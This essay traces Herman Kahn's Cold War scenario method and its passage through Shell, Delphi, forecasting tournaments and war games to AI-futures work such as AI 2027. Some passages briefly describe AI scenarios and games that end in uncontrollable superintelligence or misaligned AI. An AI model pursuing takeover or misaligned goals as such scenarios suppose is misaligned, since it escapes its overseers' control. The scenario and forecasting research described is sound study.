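# What Cold War scenario futurism teaches about imagining discontinuous technological change

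## Herman Kahn, the hydrogen bomb and the scenario

In the 1950s and 1960s a small group of American analysts wrote detailed accounts of wars that had never happened. The best known, Herman Kahn (1922–1983), was a physicist turned military strategist who called these accounts scenarios. Kahn and his colleagues described how a nuclear war might begin, how it might spread or stop, and what the survivors would find afterwards. He later used the same approach to imagine the economy, technology and politics of the year 2000. Oil companies, governments and climate scientists adopted scenarios after him, and people trying to picture the future of artificial intelligence did the same in the 2020s.

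### Kahn, RAND and the Hudson Institute

Kahn studied physics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then at Caltech, which he left with a master's degree when his money ran out. In 1947, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he joined RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. The Air Force commander Henry "Hap" Arnold had launched it as Project RAND, and its purpose, according to Galison's *The Future of Scenarios* (2014), was to forecast the character of future intercontinental war. It started inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. One of its first reports was a design study for a "world-circling spaceship". The idea sounded like science fiction, but within ten years it had grown into a major Air Force effort to build reconnaissance satellites.

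At RAND, Kahn studied how weapons and strategy affect each other. He also worked for a time on the hydrogen bomb at the Livermore laboratory in California, and advised the Atomic Energy Commission and the federal civil defence office. His lectures became a long and much-attacked book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank north of New York City, with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the institute soon had at least 80 staff, and that Kahn began to move from military strategy to long-range futurology in the mid-1960s. He and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener put five years of the institute's work into *The Year 2000* (1967), which became the standard text of the new field.

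Scenario futurism grew out of a practical problem. The United States had to buy weapons, site bases and write war plans for a kind of conflict nobody had fought. In *In Defense of Thinking*, Kahn (1962) listed some of the questions he and his colleagues had been asking. How likely is a war by accident? What would conditions be after an attack that levelled America's fifty largest cities? How many American lives would a president risk by standing firm in a crisis? A general who had commanded bombers over Germany had no more direct experience of these things than a mathematician. The only nuclear weapons ever used in war were the two atomic bombs the United States had dropped on a country that had none. Kahn called thermonuclear wars "unexperienced events", and added that the crises leading up to them were almost as unfamiliar.

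### A jump of a million and a half

A discontinuity is a jump in a technology's performance far above its earlier trend. The explosive power of a single bomb is about as clear an example as there is. The usual measure is yield, the weight of TNT that would release the same energy.

| Device | Year | Approximate yield (tons of TNT) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Slam, the largest conventional bomb of the Second World War | 1945 | 6.5 | – |
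| Hiroshima bomb | 1945 | 15,000 | 2,300 |
| "Mike", the first full-scale hydrogen device | 1952 | 10,400,000 | 700 |

From Grand Slam to Mike the factor is 1.6 million, and it took less than eight years.

Calling this a discontinuity requires comparing it with the earlier trend. The heaviest bombs that aircraft dropped in 1918 weighed about one tonne, and Grand Slam weighed about ten, a roughly tenfold increase in 27 years. At that pace, the step from Grand Slam to the Hiroshima bomb would have taken about ninety years, and yields would not even have doubled between 1945 and the Mike test.

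The difference in yield overstates the difference in destruction, because the area a blast flattens grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy. A bomb with 700 times the yield flattens about 80 times the area. Mike was also a laboratory apparatus the size of a building, which no aircraft could have carried. Strategists in the 1950s did not have the final figures. Washington had announced only that Mike released more than five million tons, and the standard figure for a fission bomb was a "nominal" 20,000 tons, which makes the ratio at least 250. Even that ratio was enough to upset them. The test destroyed the island it stood on and left a crater over a mile wide. In March 1954 another American test dropped dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles, up to 200 miles or more downwind.

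### Why military history stopped helping

Bernard Brodie, a RAND strategist, wrote the clearest contemporary account of what the jump did to strategic thought. In *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, Brodie (1957) began with the common comparison between the atomic bomb and gunpowder, and argued that it overstated gunpowder's importance.

Europeans first used gunpowder in war early in the fourteenth century, but nobody recorded the occasion. A century later, at the siege of Orléans, guns played a large part for the first time, though not a decisive one, and an arrow wounded Joan of Arc. During the American Revolution, Benjamin Franklin still seriously considered arming soldiers with bows. Modern firearms came only in the middle of the nineteenth century, some five hundred years after gunpowder's first use in war. Throughout that time, guns did jobs that the battering ram and the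 lance had done before, and armies adopted them because they did those jobs better.

Brodie thought this slowness had made military history useful. Officers learned that methods change while principles stay the same, and they could learn from campaigns as far back as antiquity. But the maxim held only because methods changed little, or at least not too abruptly. Even the aeroplane had not disproved it, because bombing took years to produce decisive results in the Second World War, and armies and navies meanwhile fought much as before. By 1945 people had enough experience of air war to write the standard treatise on it. Then, Brodie wrote, the atomic bomb changed everything.

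Brodie thought that some lessons of earlier wars still applied after the fission bomb. An attacker would have needed many such bombs, so air defence still had some value, as did the wartime knowledge of which factories to hit first. The hydrogen bomb threatened to make even these lessons obsolete, above all because it turned out cheap enough to make in large numbers. If one bomb destroys a city with all its industry, there is little point in ranking the industries. Brodie counted 54 American metropolitan areas that held over 60 per cent of the country's industrial capital and 65 million people. Wartime experience was also a misleading guide to casualties. The Hamburg raids of July 1943 destroyed about half the city's housing and caused casualties of about three per cent of the population. A hydrogen bomb would kill far more people for each house destroyed, since it would give less warning,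 strike in a single instant, defeat many shelters and leave radioactivity behind.

Brodie's best evidence that old experience was doing harm came from official documents. A British defence paper of 1954 had predicted that after the first nuclear exchange the two sides would carry on a "broken-backed" war, recovering their strength as they fought. Brodie thought this projected the last war onto the next. It assumed that the armies would still have ports, railways and a working government behind them, and those would be gone. He also saw that nobody seemed to know how to plan for such a war. Even if planners were willing to start from national disaster, he wrote, "the data and the imagination would be much too weak."

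Brodie's case has limits. No thermonuclear war has taken place, so his picture of one remains an inference, however strong. He also relied on precedents. He used Hamburg to set a lower bound, and he quoted a British air marshal who had lived through the 1935 Quetta earthquake, which destroyed a city in under a minute, as a better guide to nuclear attack than most bombing raids. History was therefore still useful, provided one looked beyond the history of war. Brodie was also wary of people who follow a new idea to its logical end. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet saw early that aircraft would transform war, but went badly wrong because he reasoned so consistently from a few critical assumptions that were false. Brodie thought soldiers who accepted the new weapon but kept many of their old ideas had generally done better, because their inconsistency gave them some protection against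 error. His warning also applies to anyone who builds a long story on a few premises.

### What a scenario is

Brodie had found a shortage of data and of imagination. Kahn could do nothing about the data, but he used the scenario to address the shortage of imagination. Vector's *Facing the Strategic Sublime* (2022) cites "ersatz experience" as the RAND phrase for what the scenario supplied.

The word "scenario" came from show business. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat the story that the humorist and screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested it because the current Hollywood term, "screenplay", did not sound dignified enough. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized making up a story over forecasting. In his 1962 book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, quoted by Galison, he defined a scenario as the result of trying to describe "in more or less detail some hypothetical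 sequence of events." A slightly tighter definition is a hypothetical sequence of events, told in some detail, that leads from the present to a stated situation.

One of Kahn's examples opens with a nuclear explosion at an American bomber base near Mobile, Alabama, which kills 50,000 people. The president learns that the location fits an accident or sabotage and that an enemy bomb is unlikely. The players then have to decide what to do. The purpose was to make officials discover, before a real crisis, what they would want to know and which choices would close off others. The example was not a prediction that a bomb would go off near Mobile.

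Unlike a scenario, a forecast claims that something will happen by a given time, with a stated or implied probability. "The Soviet Union will have two hundred long-range missiles by 1963, at odds of three to one" would be a forecast, and one could check in 1963 whether it was right. An account of how an uprising in East Germany draws in outside powers and ends in a nuclear exchange is a scenario, and the absence of that war does not refute it. Muehlhauser quotes Kahn's rule that the scenario "ought not to be used as a predictive device."

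A plan sets out what its owner intends to do, while a scenario also includes accidents and the opponent's moves, which lets the planner test the plan. People at RAND did not always distinguish the two. Spaniol and Rowland cite a RAND author who complained in 1968 that each group of specialists had its own idea of a scenario and dismissed everyone else's as mere "plans" or "assumptions".

In the introduction to Kahn's *The Year 2000*, the sociologist Daniel Bell denied that the book was prophecy. He wrote that nobody can predict single events or turning points, but that resources, customs and long-running trends constrain them, and that the book tried to sketch those constraints.

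These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a government guide to the method, notes that a scenario normally claims less confidence than a forecast, but that readers must still find it likely enough to be worth their time. Every scenario therefore implies some claim about probability, usually without a number. Kahn's own practice was also mixed. The same book that disclaims prediction lists one hundred technical innovations as very likely by the year 2000, and Muehlhauser reasonably treats those as forecasts. Anyone judging Kahn's record must first decide which of his statements to count as forecasts.

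The use of the word "scenario" has also shifted since Kahn's day. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions and counted the most common words. Words about the future and outside events made up 45 per cent of the total, followed by words about plausibility and story form at 34 per cent. They also found that scenarios are supposed to come in sets and to differ meaningfully from one another. Kahn's 1962 sentence requires neither plausibility nor a set, although he valued both. The set matters because a reader given only one scenario has nothing to compare it with.

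### Narrative AI scenarios

Since the early 2020s a number of writers, many of them researchers or forecasters, have produced narrative AI scenarios, which are dated stories of how AI and its consequences might develop. The best known is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company through the next few years to two alternative endings. Most of these stories centre on the point at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, after which progress runs far ahead of its earlier trend. The writers say they use scenarios because past experience is a poor guide to what comes next, a reason Kahn would have recognised. In one respect, though, their task is harder than his was in 1960. The hydrogen bomb had already exploded when Kahn wrote about it, and physicists could measure what it did. He had to imagine how governments and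 survivors would behave in a world that contained it. A writer on AI also has to imagine the technological jump itself and put a date on it. Kahn attempted something closer to that only in *The Year 2000*, with its list of inventions yet to come.

In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn wrote that progress was so fast and the problems so unprecedented "that it is difficult to believe that muddling through will work." Seven years later, he was also worried about people expecting too much change. In *The Next Thirty-Three Years*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) observed that scientists and engineers often overestimate the social effects of new technology and become too hopeful or too gloomy, while people versed in history and culture trust too much in continuity. A vivid story can correct this trust in continuity, but it can also make the overestimation worse. Can detailed stories help people foresee a technology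 that breaks the trend, and how much error do they introduce?

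## How Kahn built scenarios and alternative worlds

Kahn explained his method in pieces, over several books and many lectures. He relied on abstract models, scenarios and war games, which a chapter title in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) calls "Some Strange Aids to Thought". A model reduces a situation to a few named features. A scenario puts the detail back and follows events through time. In a war game, several people make the decisions, so no single author controls what happens next.

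Kahn took the idea of the abstract model from physics, where physicists pick out the qualities of a real situation that interest them and calculate with those alone. He thought a strategist who did the same could define terms and discuss principles more clearly than with real examples. Alan Shuttleworth quotes this reasoning in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, his review of Kahn's 1962 book in New Left Review.

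Kahn's most notorious model was the Doomsday Machine, an imaginary device that would destroy the world automatically if an enemy committed some stated provocation. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of excerpts from his books, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine would certainly be frightening and inexorable, but nobody could control it. The example shows, without any dates, places or people, that a more terrifying threat can be a worse one.

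### What went into a scenario

Kahn began a scenario with the weapons on each side and how well each side protected them. These facts determined much of the story before anyone in it made a decision. For instance, an attacker can destroy bomber bases by exploding weapons in the air, but missile silos require explosions at ground level, which do far more harm to the surrounding population. The number of people killed under the same war plan therefore depends on what the country under attack has built.

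The scenario writer then had to give each side its aims. Kahn held that an attacker's first objective is to limit the damage to himself, so a Soviet planner in one of his scenarios thinks mainly about how the Americans could still retaliate. Kahn also warned against assuming what Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had called "U.S.-preferred attacks", the ones that would best suit American defences, because a sensible Soviet planner might prefer something else.

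Kahn's story also needed a way for the war to begin, and he sorted the possibilities into four kinds: an accident, a misreading of the other side, a deliberate first strike, and a "catalytic" war that a third party sets off. He wanted readers to take unlikely openings seriously, and reminded them that in December 1938 Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 against war in the coming year. On 7 August 1939, ten of twelve European reporters in a poll still expected peace. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September. These two hand-picked cases show that well-informed people can be badly wrong about war, but not how often they are.

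### How the chain of events worked

From there the author moves from one decision to the next, asking each time what the person deciding knows, what he fears and what he can still do. The clearest example in Wohlstetter's excerpts is the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose each side keeps its bombers where a first strike could destroy them on the ground, and a minor crisis breaks out. Soviet leaders can see that the American bombers are an easy target, and that the Americans know this and so have a reason to attack before losing them. That gives the Soviets a reason to strike first, even if they would rather have peace, and the Americans can reason the same way.

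The war in this story starts without anyone wanting it. If one side protects its bombers, though, the war doesn't start, because a country that can survive an attack can wait and see. Kahn could therefore recommend protecting the bombers without knowing how likely the crisis was. I think this kind of result is the best argument for the method.

Some decision points already existed in military procedure. In April 1958 the American government explained that bombers sent off on a warning would go no farther than a fixed point unless the President gave a further, unequivocal order to continue to their targets. A scenario writer could imagine the President at that moment, with the bombers waiting, and ask what he would need to know.

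Kahn also thought most people ended the story too early. They imagined what he called a "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything at once. Shuttleworth describes two of his alternatives. In one, the two sides destroy each other's cities one for one until someone calls a halt. In the other, they attack only military targets and try to spare the cities. Both depend on leaders who can stop. Kahn argued that once a president's anger had cooled, he would see that revenge could not undo the damage and would try to make the best of what was left. Everything later in the scenario depends on that guess about how a president would act in an unprecedented position.

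In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn turned these choices into a ladder of 44 rungs, from a low-level crisis up to all-out war. He called it a "methodological device", a convenient list of the options open to each side. Many paths lead up the ladder, and he insisted that none was inevitable. The ladder is something like a scenario without names and dates, since a writer could start on any rung and ask what would send the two sides up or down.

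In games, the players made the decisions instead of the author. According to the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, whose book on Kahn was reviewed in Christianity Today, players received a jumble of details and incomplete information with each move, which gave them a sense of reality. Kahn and his colleagues cared less about who won than about what the players gained from playing. She calls it "a training of intuition". The accuracy of that intuition couldn't be checked, since there had been no real nuclear war to compare it with.

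### What came out, and what it was for

The wars in *On Thermonuclear War* end with estimates of the dead and, as Farsight notes, with descriptions of how ordinary people would live and rebuild. Kahn knew that precise-looking figures could mislead, but he argued that people cannot communicate even a hunch accurately without numbers. He said he had scattered words such as "might" and "about" through the text to keep readers from taking the figures as certain.

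Kahn sometimes used simple calculations. The host who introduced him at a Tufts University lecture, recorded as *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, credited him with the point that a one-in-fifty risk of nuclear war amounts to about even odds by the year 2000. The one-in-fifty figure is an assumption, but the arithmetic is correct if the risk applies to each year, because the chance of avoiding war for 33 years is then 0.98 to the power of 33, or about 51 per cent.

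Kahn gave several reasons for building scenarios and alternative worlds. The publisher's summary of *On Thermonuclear War* quotes his aim as "avoiding disaster and buying time". He also wanted a small, precise vocabulary for arguing about defence. In the preface to *On Escalation*, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Herman Kahn* (2009), he offered "propaedeutic and heuristic methodologies", meaning introductory tools that help people think. *The Year 2000* ends with nine objectives for research on the future. The first is to stretch the imagination, and the seventh is to provide specific knowledge and conclusions.

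At a meeting of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences commission on the year 2000, Kahn described a more modest benefit, preparation, which a group can gain even if its forecasts are poor. In the discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, he said that RAND's predictions in its best years may have been wrong, but the people who made them had worked through the objections so thoroughly that outsiders almost never raised one they hadn't considered.

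### Eight world wars

The longest worked example is the third part of *On Thermonuclear War*, which runs from World War I to World War VIII. Kahn divided it into "the real past", "the hypothetical past" and "present and future". The first two wars were real. He set World Wars III and IV in 1951 and 1956, which had already passed when he lectured on the subject in 1959, and the other four in the near future, about four years apart. Each war came with a new generation of weapons.

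Kahn used real wars as examples of how states behave. He studied Hitler's diplomacy of the 1930s in detail because he saw in it "an obvious prototype for a future aggressor armed with H-bombs". He also imagined wars in the recent past, which let him change the weapons while keeping the politics familiar. The hydrogen bomb arrived between his imagined wars of 1951 and 1956, and Kahn explained how it changed the questions an analyst had to ask. An analyst would ask how much of the country was destroyed after an attack with fission bombs, but whether the country would continue at all after an attack with many hydrogen bombs.

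| War | Date | Main weapons in Kahn's account | What the United States actually had in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 1951 | Fission bombs and long-range bombers | A few hundred fission bombs; B-36 and B-50 bombers |
| IV | 1956 | Hydrogen bombs and jet bombers | Hydrogen bombs since 1954; B-47s and the first B-52s |
| V | 1961 | The first intercontinental missiles, alongside bombers | Atlas missiles since 1959 and Polaris submarines since 1960; bombers still the main force |
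| VI | 1965 | Solid-fuel missiles such as Minuteman | About 800 Minutemen in silos |
| VII | 1969 | Cheap, simple bombs and missiles | 1,000 Minutemen; nuclear weapons still expensive and in few hands |
| VIII | 1973 | A further generation of weapons | Missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, since 1970 |

Up to 1965 the two right-hand columns agree well, but this is less impressive than it looks because 1951 and 1956 were already past when Kahn gave his lectures. Atlas, Polaris and Minuteman were all under development by then, so he could predict much of the rest from what the Air Force and Navy had on order. He was less reliable on the Soviet Union. He saw an opening for Soviet blackmail if the "missile gap" was real, but by late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

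Kahn's record is mixed on technologies that were not already on order. He thought missile defence was unlikely to work well against a massive Soviet attack. That judgement was sound, as the one American system of the period, Safeguard, became fully operational in 1975 and shut down within months. But he kept expecting a cheap bomb that never arrived, and in *On Escalation* he thought small, cheap fusion weapons were very likely within a decade or two. He also described how fifty or sixty inexperienced countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a year or two in the 1980s or 1990s, though only nine countries had them by 2025.

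Weapons that arrive on schedule can still fail in use. In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn listed what can spoil a planned attack, including unreliable data, leaks and equipment that performs worse in the field, and wrote that nobody could accurately calculate how far the results might vary. A scenario author cannot name an unexpected failure in advance, but can assume that something important will fail and write a story that accounts for it.

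Kahn's eight wars were also compatible with different opinions about how likely any of them was, and his own opinion changed. In the preface to the 1960 book, he feared a cataclysm by 2000, and perhaps as early as 1965. At Tufts he said that since 1962 he had thought the world fairly stable and a major nuclear war hard to start, though he grew less confident of this each year.

### From long trends to alternative worlds

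For *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener needed something broader than a chain of military decisions. As they explained in their article for *Toward the Year 2000*, they started with a "multifold trend" of thirteen connected developments in Western society, most of which they traced back hundreds of years. These included a more worldly culture, the growth of scientific knowledge, rising wealth, urbanisation, literacy and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They expected all thirteen to continue for at least another 33 years.

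Kahn and Wiener next divided the century into thirds and asked what a sensible person would have projected in 1900 and again in 1933. In 1900 that person would have missed the First World War, the fall of five dynasties and the Great Depression, and in 1933 the scale of the next war, the mass murders, and the division of the world between two superpowers. They conceded that probably no individual or research group would have predicted most of these things.

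They projected the last third of the century anyway, and called the result "surprise-free". It adjusts simple extrapolation for whatever theory and evidence lead people to expect. Simple extrapolation gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, and the surprise-free projection gave 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the added judgement helped here, though not everywhere. For the American economy, they gave a range from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, and put their best estimate near the top. Output roughly tripled between 1965 and 2000, to about $2,200 billion, which was inside the range but far below their best estimate.

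The projection also left out a long list of possible shocks, including war, revolution, famine, depression, a revival of fascism, new religious movements and a dynamic China growing at 10 per cent a year. China did grow at roughly that rate from the 1980s.

Kahn and Wiener then expanded the projection into a "Standard World", a single coherent picture that they considered the least improbable. In it, half of all Americans would live in three giant urban regions, which they named "Boswash", "Chipitts" and "Sansan", each with its own temperament. Boswash, from Boston to Washington, would have the bankers and the tired intellectuals. Sansan, on the Californian coast, would have an informal "Bar-B-Q" culture.

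To keep readers from settling on this one picture, they added eight standard departures from it, the canonical variations.

| Type of world | Variations |
|---|---|
| More integrated | Nations cooperate mainly for stability; nations cooperate mainly for development |
| More inward-looking | Communism loses force; democratic morale weakens while Communism keeps some energy; Europe or Japan becomes dynamic |
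| Greater disarray | Communism loses force; Communism becomes dynamic while democratic morale weakens; Europe or Japan becomes dynamic |

A scenario is a sequence of events that could lead to the situation a variation describes. The book sketches routes to the disarray worlds through the collapse of NATO, a nuclear exchange, a Soviet political offensive in Europe, and an American withdrawal after the United States takes on too many commitments.

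All eight variations are political. In each, Kahn and Wiener assumed that the ten major powers would grow more or less as in the baseline, and even the disarray worlds contain no large central war. They deliberately kept the variations fairly close to the surprise-free projection. They put nuclear wars, a major depression and other "nightmares" in separate chapters, and listed less likely inventions and ten "far-out possibilities" apart from the hundred they considered very likely. For anyone interested in discontinuities, this design has a serious gap, because the eight worlds include many ways for alliances to shift but none in which a new technology overturns the growth path they all share.

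### Kahn's doubts and Shuttleworth's complaint

Kahn was frank about how much of this was invention. He and Wiener wrote that over long periods the curve of probabilities often looks flat, with no course of events more likely than another. To explore predictions, one must "to some extent 'make them up.'" They compared the forecaster to Buridan's ass, the animal in the old puzzle that starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In their view, an almost arbitrary choice was better than none.

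The social scientist Fred Iklé, writing in the same volume, used the same donkey to show the danger of making a prediction only to escape indecision. People who do this have to invent a difference between futures where they can see none, and then they tend to play up the evidence for their choice and play down the rest. Iklé thought an honest coin toss was sometimes better. His point applies directly to the Standard World, which began as a convenient baseline and gained details such as bankers and barbecues.

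Kahn and Wiener also warned that it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many political and technological surprises. Only a theory that forced facts to fit, they wrote, could reduce even the next ten or fifteen years to one of their themes. At Tufts, Kahn said that one reason for such studies was to guide foreign policy, but he admitted that his group did not yet do them well enough to trust the guidance.

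Shuttleworth thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. He mocked the claim that civil defence could keep a nuclear war from meaning total devastation, writing that if everyone moved to the moon, a war on earth would have very few casualties. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible under certain conditions, but the dispute was over whether anyone could bring those conditions about. Shuttleworth accepted that a war confined to military targets was possible in theory. Kahn also argued that such wars were feasible, and that the United States should adopt a strategy to force a conflict with the Soviet Union into this form.

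Abstract models may well help people define terms and see principles, as Kahn argued, but advice to a government also needs evidence that leaders under attack would think clearly and that their orders would still get through. In *On Escalation*, Kahn wrote that after a nuclear exchange everyone would more likely be extraordinarily cautious than respond blindly. The same book gives reason to doubt this, because Kahn also wrote that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong", and that nobody could construct a story about it that would fully persuade a sceptical audience.

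## How scenario methods passed from RAND to writers on AI

Kahn told stories, attached numbers to some of his claims and watched colleagues play out crises as games. From the 1960s on, different groups developed these practices separately. Someone who began writing about advanced AI in the 2010s could easily have come across one practice without the other two.

Two groups may use similar methods simply because they faced the same problem, so influence is easier to suggest than to prove. A link counts as documented if the later group names the earlier one or if the same people took part in both, and otherwise it counts only as a resemblance.

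### Scenario planning: several worlds, no odds

Royal Dutch Shell set up a planning department in 1959, and its planners at first extrapolated from past trends. In 1965, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, they added a computerised system to predict the company's finances. Two Shell planners, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, preferred scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that they knew the American work that began with Kahn, and also a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel that concentrated on what ought to happen. They required only that a scenario be plausible, and did not assign probabilities or make recommendations. Wack also replaced Kahn's move-by-move sequences with descriptions of situations managers might face, and made the managers think about how they would cope.

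The link from Kahn to Shell is documented, though mostly by people looking back decades later. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes the method's roots as "usually attributed" to Kahn and Wiener. The magazine *strategy+business* traces the method further back, to brief stories Kahn told at RAND in the late 1940s. Shell's break with Kahn over probability was less sharp than it sounds, since Kahn seldom put odds on a scenario. Shell also had commercial reasons for its scenarios. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the company used them to answer arguments about oil from OPEC, the exporters' organisation, and from the Club of Rome, which warned of limits to growth.

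Consultants then spread the technique. In *Scenario planning*, the Californian research institute SRI credits Kahn with originating it and lists Shell, ARCO and DuPont among the users of SRI's own approach. Harvard Business Review cites a US government estimate that, by the early 2000s, 85 per cent of the scenario studies in one survey derived from Shell's process, so anyone who learned scenario planning after that probably learned Wack's version.

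Some AI researchers adopted scenario planning openly. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the research group Convergence Analysis recommended it as a complement to forecasting, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods gave reliable predictions. Government foresight units were also involved. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 meeting in Ottawa where about thirty officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five AI futures, ranging from a stall in progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs had led strategic foresight at the OECD, and Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, lent facilitators. The aim was for participants to ask what would follow if each future happened, instead of which was most likely.

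The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations built a more elaborate set of scenarios, published as *The future of AI*. Its staff listed 25 factors and cut them to nine that either happen or do not, such as automated AI research and a binding international treaty. These made 512 combinations. The staff threw out those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. After rounds of expert comment, they had five scenarios, each with two endings. The think tank considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously on its own terms.

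The Centre's set avoids one weakness of Kahn and Wiener's eight alternative worlds, which all shared the same path of technological growth. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slows, and in its "Take-off" scenario, AI systems fully automate AI research and superintelligence follows. But the staff left a sharper discontinuity off their list of nine, a leap from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. They reasoned that it would mostly raise the chance of misalignment, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from their developers' intentions, and they already had a factor for that.

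### Quantified judgement: odds without stories

RAND's best-known technique for collecting numerical estimates from experts was Delphi. In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an account of an early trial. They asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires without ever meeting, and between rounds they received information that others had asked for or had used in their reasoning. Their first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody could tell whether the later estimates were more accurate.

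Later researchers dealt with this by asking questions whose answers they could check. From the 1970s psychologists measured calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right, and found that people were often much too sure. Forecasting tournaments applied the same test to world events. Contestants give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and after that date the organisers score only the probability, whatever the reasoning behind it. The best-known tournament began in 2011 with money from IARPA, the research office of the US intelligence agencies.

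Forecasting tournaments have several sources, and Delphi is at most one of them. Like tournaments, Delphi collected separate estimates and let people revise them. But the Brier score, the standard measure of error in tournaments, came from the US Weather Bureau in 1950, and the research on overconfidence came from university psychologists.

The step from tournaments to AI 2027 is much better documented. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to *About Us* by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published AI 2027. The forecasting company FutureSearch also supplied independent estimates for the scenario. The RAND platform began at Georgetown University in 2020 and moved to RAND later, so there was no continuity, despite RAND's name on the leaderboard. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive when Pruet,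 Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed him for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, had earlier directed IARPA. RAND seems to have adopted tournament forecasting from elsewhere more than it passed the method on to others.

Delphi itself has had less visible influence. The Centre for Future Generations cites Dalkey and Helmer, and over several months it had twenty experts write comments on its drafts and debate them with one another online. The Centre kept Delphi's repeated rounds but dropped the separation of the experts and the numerical estimates that made the method distinctive.

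### Games: other people make the decisions

Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran RAND's political games of 1955 and 1956. Each team played a government, and referees ruled out moves a real government could not make. A role called "Nature" covered events outside any government's control, such as famines, the deaths of leaders and some technical advances.

In the AI game Intelligence Rising, players compete partly by developing new technologies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than thirty early events, each with 3 to 70 participants. At first players invented their own roles, and a facilitator decided what happened. In a later version, eight players played the American and Chinese presidents and defence chiefs, and the chief executives and AI laboratory heads at Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn they divided a limited supply of research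 talent among possible technologies, then rolled one die for each unit of talent to see whether the research succeeded.

There is some evidence that acting out a conflict helps people foresee it. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on real conflicts whose outcomes the researchers could check. Both experts and novices forecast badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups who played the parts and interacted with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. This supports using games to predict how people respond to each other, but it is much less certain whether the finding applies to a conflict involving a superhuman machine.

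In almost all the AI games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. This result is hard to interpret, because a game built around a tree of technologies encourages players to advance through it. The designers also chose a fast timeline, partly to make the game more dramatic, and they warn players about this bias after every session.

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than thirty times, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 of those sessions. Eight to fourteen people play for four hours. They start in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

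Steven Adler played the AI in one session, which he recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and a roll of the dice decided his character's goals. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Adler noted that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A session like this can show how powerful people might react to a sudden jump in technology, but it gives no evidence that the jump will happen, because the organisers built it into the scenario.

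Like the RAND games, the AI Futures Project's exercise uses teams, a referee and an element of chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's gaming of a war over Taiwan, which shows the kind of exercise they had in mind but not where they learned it. Intelligence Rising's designers document a link to RAND in a later paper.

### Who cites Kahn?

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) refers directly to Kahn, which is rare in writing about AI futures.

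| Work on AI | Cites Kahn? | Cold War or scenario work it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues, 2019 | No | Harvey DeWeerd on building scenarios (1974); a RAND report on cyberspace security (1997) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*; Wack at Shell; Dalkey on nuclear gaming |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | No | US military games about Taiwan, as a comparison |
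| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | No | Dalkey and Helmer on Delphi; recent scenarios from RAND and Shell |
| Pruet and colleagues, 2026 | No | Brodie and Thomas Schelling on strategy; Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists |

Even the one clear case is weaker than it looks. Intelligence Rising had been running for years before Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited Kahn. The first paper on the game cited DeWeerd, a military historian who had worked at RAND, but not Kahn. The designers may have recognised Kahn as a predecessor later, without having learned much from him.

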